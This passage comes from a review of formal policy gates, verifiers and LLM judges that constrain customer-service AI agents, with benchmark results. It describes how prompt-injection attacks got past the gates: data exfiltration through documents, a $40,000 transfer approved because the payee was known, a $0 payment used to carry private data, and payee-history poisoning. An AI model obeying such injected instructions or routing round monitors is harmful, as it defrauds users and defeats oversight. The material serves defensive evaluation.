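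*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a traditional proof. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and a contract that the function must satisfy. For the cancellation clause, the contract might require the answer "deny" whenever none of the four grounds holds. The verifier Nagini then proves that the function satisfies the contract. But the model derives both the function and the contract from the same prose. If it took "within the last 24 hours" to mean the 24 hours before departure, the mistake could appear in both, and the proof would succeed. De Millo and colleagues warned about this lack of independence.

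*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that uses rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from a database, and records which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each action. Suppose an agent is summarising a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to an outsider. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to send it. A rule in FORGE blocks any outgoing email that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data, even through a long chain of steps. A filter that checked only the call to send the email might treat it as ordinary.

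| System | What formal methods establish | How anyone checks that the rules match the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, NOMOS | each rule can work with the available tools | majority vote, then replay on old conversations |
| Mondl and colleagues, Cedar rules | the rules are valid and don't contradict each other | a language model compares them with the text |
| Miculicich and colleagues, VeriGuard | the policy code satisfies its contract | the user reviews the contract |
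| Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE | the rules give exactly one result for any set of facts | manual review, plus automated comparison with the text |

Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every action before it takes effect, the recorded facts are true, and the policy expresses what the user wants.

The test results for VeriGuard give little evidence that the proof itself matters. VeriGuard reduced attackers' success rate to zero on a benchmark of attacks against agents, but so did a simpler defense that asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. VeriGuard let the agent complete more of its tasks than the simpler defense did, 63% against 40% with one model, but the difference could be due to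 how VeriGuard intervened.

### Rules that don't match their clauses

A formal rule can pass every structural check and still mean the opposite of the policy clause it formalizes. A telecom policy in the benchmark requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying conversations that an agent had completed successfully without the gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

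This test can miss smaller errors. The airline doesn't let passengers modify basic economy flights, but it does let them change cabin if they keep the same flights. One tool handles both kinds of change, and the rule blocks it for every basic economy booking. In a sample of refusals, all 15 that this rule produced blocked attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues count four of those refusals as wrong. A comparison with a separate, hand-written set of rules couldn't reveal the error, because those rules contained the same mistake.

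Some clauses have more than one reasonable translation. The airline requires "explicit user confirmation" before changes, but doesn't specify whether one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together. The agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3% of its calls if each change needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover them all. Someone at the airline should decide which reading is right. Staff could also approve the finished rules, although the smart home example shows that people may accept each part without noticing what the parts forbid together.

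Published error rates for the translation step vary widely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) describes a system that correctly classified 86.9% of the rules in a university's policies as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. At that rate, if errors were independent, the system would classify every rule in a ten-rule policy correctly only about 25% of the time.

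The system's score for this classification, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.81 to 0.37 on lease contracts, and its score for permissions alone was only 0.04. Kaewsawee and colleagues trace this to wording such as "shall be entitled to", which grants a permission in a lease, while the system associates "shall" with obligations. If an airline wrote that passengers "shall be entitled to a refund", such a system might classify taking the refund as an obligation.

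The compiler can also miss a clause altogether. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The gate let through 40 retail violations, 21 of which involved two clauses it had no rule for. One of these clauses restricts which card a refund can go to.

### What a correct rule can't see

Even a correct rule depends on facts that a program may be unable to obtain, such as the passenger's real reason for cancelling, since the passenger can falsely claim to be ill. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations ignore the reason. They also ignore the requirement that the agent list the details of a change before the passenger agrees to it, because the team considers this impossible to check mechanically. A program that looks only for a "yes" wouldn't notice if the agent described one booking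 and then cancelled another.

A condition's name can suggest a stricter check than the program performs. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in documents that an agent reads. In the banking tasks, one rule requires that the user has requested an action, but the gate counts any payment to a known payee as requested. In one task, the user had only asked a question, but the agent followed an attacker's instructions and sent $40,000 in four instalments. The gate approved all four because the payee was in the account's history.

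False data can enter in several ways. In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's request and fills in the inputs of the proved function. In one example from VeriGuard's instructions, a request to email two people gives an address for one but only a name, Dona, for the other. The expected answer includes an address for Dona anyway. If a policy forbade emails outside the company, the function might correctly approve an address that the model had invented. NOMOS avoids this by reading facts from the fields of tool replies, but those can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could send a customer a small payment, appear in the account's history, and so become a known payee.

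A tool may also do more than its description suggests. In another AgentDojo attack, the agent tried to transfer $0 with the customer's private data in the subject line, which turned the payment tool into a way to send messages. The gate blocked the transfer because the recipient wasn't a known payee, but it would have allowed the same message to a known one. If a tool listed as a harmless seat lookup also reserved the seat, a gate that checks only tools listed as making changes would not check the reservation.

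Some harmful behavior involves no tool call at all. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, five attacks succeeded despite the gate, and in four of them the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a place to the user. An airline agent could also promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that their Cedar rules can deny tool calls but can't stop an agent from saying something.

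A gate works only if the agent cannot act without going through it. In 2026, developers found that test environments they had assumed were isolated were not, so a proof that relied on that isolation would have been based on a false assumption about the environment.

### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can interpret a conversation in ways that a fixed rule can't. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, estimate that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the agent offered insurance and the passenger answered. They therefore have a second language model read the whole conversation and the policy before each change, then either approve the change or tell the agent what is missing. When they hid the conversation from the second model, the agent failed in all 104 runs that required a change, because the second model couldn't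 tell legitimate changes from violations.

Kang and colleagues also criticise FORGE's published airline rules because they search messages for keywords, which fails when a customer uses different words. A language model is much more likely to interpret "go ahead, that's fine" as a yes.

But a language model also makes mistakes that a program wouldn't. To audit the hand-written rules, Yu and colleagues used a leading language model to judge about 160 calls. Its verdict differed from that of the rules in 77 of them. The records showed that the model had the facts wrong in 30 of those cases, and that the rules had missed a violation in only 3. Most of the rest depended on how one interprets the confirmation clause. Four times, the model wrongly classed a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour cancellation ground.

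A check that runs only when the agent is about to change something can also come too late. In telecom support, an agent may have to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and confirm the result without changing anything in the company's system. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a language model to turn the policy into a flowchart. After each customer message, a judge tracks the agent's position in the flowchart and recommends the next step. With this guidance, the share of telecom tasks that the agent completed in all four trials rose from 19% to 61%. In a separate check of the order of steps, the agent both succeeded and followed the required procedure in 56% of runs, compared with 18% without the guide.

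Kang and colleagues describe PolicyGuide as "not a guarantee" and advise against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions. They prove that even a perfect judge with the power to block can guarantee correct procedure only if it checks before every step where the agent could first go wrong. Their judge is imperfect and checks less often than that. PolicyGuide also stops only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so the change goes through if the agent ignores the advice and repeats the call. If the judge crashes, the agent continues without it.

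### Compliance and useful work

The table shows the share of airline tasks that agents passed in every trial, with five trials for NOMOS and four for the other two systems. The agents also differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| System | Agent's language model | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, NOMOS | Gemma, 26 billion weights | 20% | 32% |
| Yu and colleagues, NOMOS | Llama, 70 billion weights | 14% | 44% |
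| Kang and colleagues, PolicyGuard | GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% |
| Kang and colleagues, PolicyGuard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |
| Kang and colleagues, PolicyGuide | GPT 5.4 | 46% | 62% |
| Kang and colleagues, PolicyGuide | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |

Among Gemma's calls to change something, the share that broke the encoded rules fell with NOMOS from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues reimplemented PolicyGuard and found no significant difference in task success between PolicyGuard and the NOMOS gate. PolicyGuard's judge made each conversation take 74% longer, while the gate decides in microseconds.

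Part of the gain on airline tasks probably comes from refusing more often. PolicyGuard counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent should refuse, so an agent that refused every change might pass up to 48% of the tasks. With the gate, the two agents in NOMOS passed 47.6% and 46.8% of individual runs. The Llama agent made only 28 calls to change something in 250 runs, down from 413. The policy requires refusal in those 24 tasks, so the improvement is real, but it may not carry over to a business where most requests are legitimate. PolicyGuide counts only 7 of the 114 retail tasks as calling for a refusal, and the gate made no significant difference to success in retail.

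The figures for the Cedar rules need similar caution. Mondl and colleagues applied the rules to recordings of agents working with medical records. In tasks without an attacker, the agent tried to change a record in 259 runs, and the rules would have blocked 253 of them. A rule that blocked every change would have scored slightly better. The test was meant to measure how much of the policy the rules covered. A live agent might have asked for confirmation and tried again, but the test doesn't show whether an agent could do its job under these rules.

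A strict rule can block most legitimate work. On AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, NOMOS reduced the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's task success rate without any attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Its rules let the agent write only to people, channels and web pages that the user had named. Many ordinary requests, such as summarising an article that a colleague posted, require the agent to act on something it found by reading, and the attacks rely on the same behaviour.

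Dantas and colleagues call this kind of loss the "verifier tax". In one study they review, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Yu and colleagues' later result is more encouraging. With the gate, 47.6% of the Gemma agent's airline runs succeeded without a violation, up from 32.4%. The evidence is thin in both directions. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. They say the most important open problems include translating requirements faithfully and ensuring the safety of whole plans rather than single actions.

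### When a gate is worth having

The best argument for these gates is that they don't rely on the agent's good judgment. Mondl and colleagues point out that an attacker can't persuade a rule engine to ignore its rules. Yu and colleagues applied the ten airline rules they had compiled for the Gemma agent, unchanged, to Llama, which broke the policy more often. Llama's violation rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. In the banking tasks, the Gemma agent tried to send money to the attacker's account or set the attacker's password in 183 attack runs, and the gate refused in every one.

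A deterministic gate also gives the same answer whenever it has the same facts. If a passenger complains about a refusal, the airline can replay the case, find the rule responsible and correct it for everyone. But a wrong rule fails every time, as the cabin rule does, whereas a language model might sometimes get the case right.

How far outsiders can inspect a gate depends on what its makers publish. Yu and colleagues publish all their rules, and a reader who knows that one tool handles both flights and cabins can spot the cabin error. But they keep the code that evaluates the conditions private, so a passenger could read that the gate blocks "ineligible" cancellations but could not find out how the code tests for eligibility.

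The two approaches can work together. Kang and colleagues suggest adding deterministic monitors to PolicyGuide for requirements that people can state formally. An airline could use a monitor to check the booking date and ticket class, and a language model to judge whether the insurance covers the passenger's reason. Any formal guarantee would then apply only to what the monitor checks.
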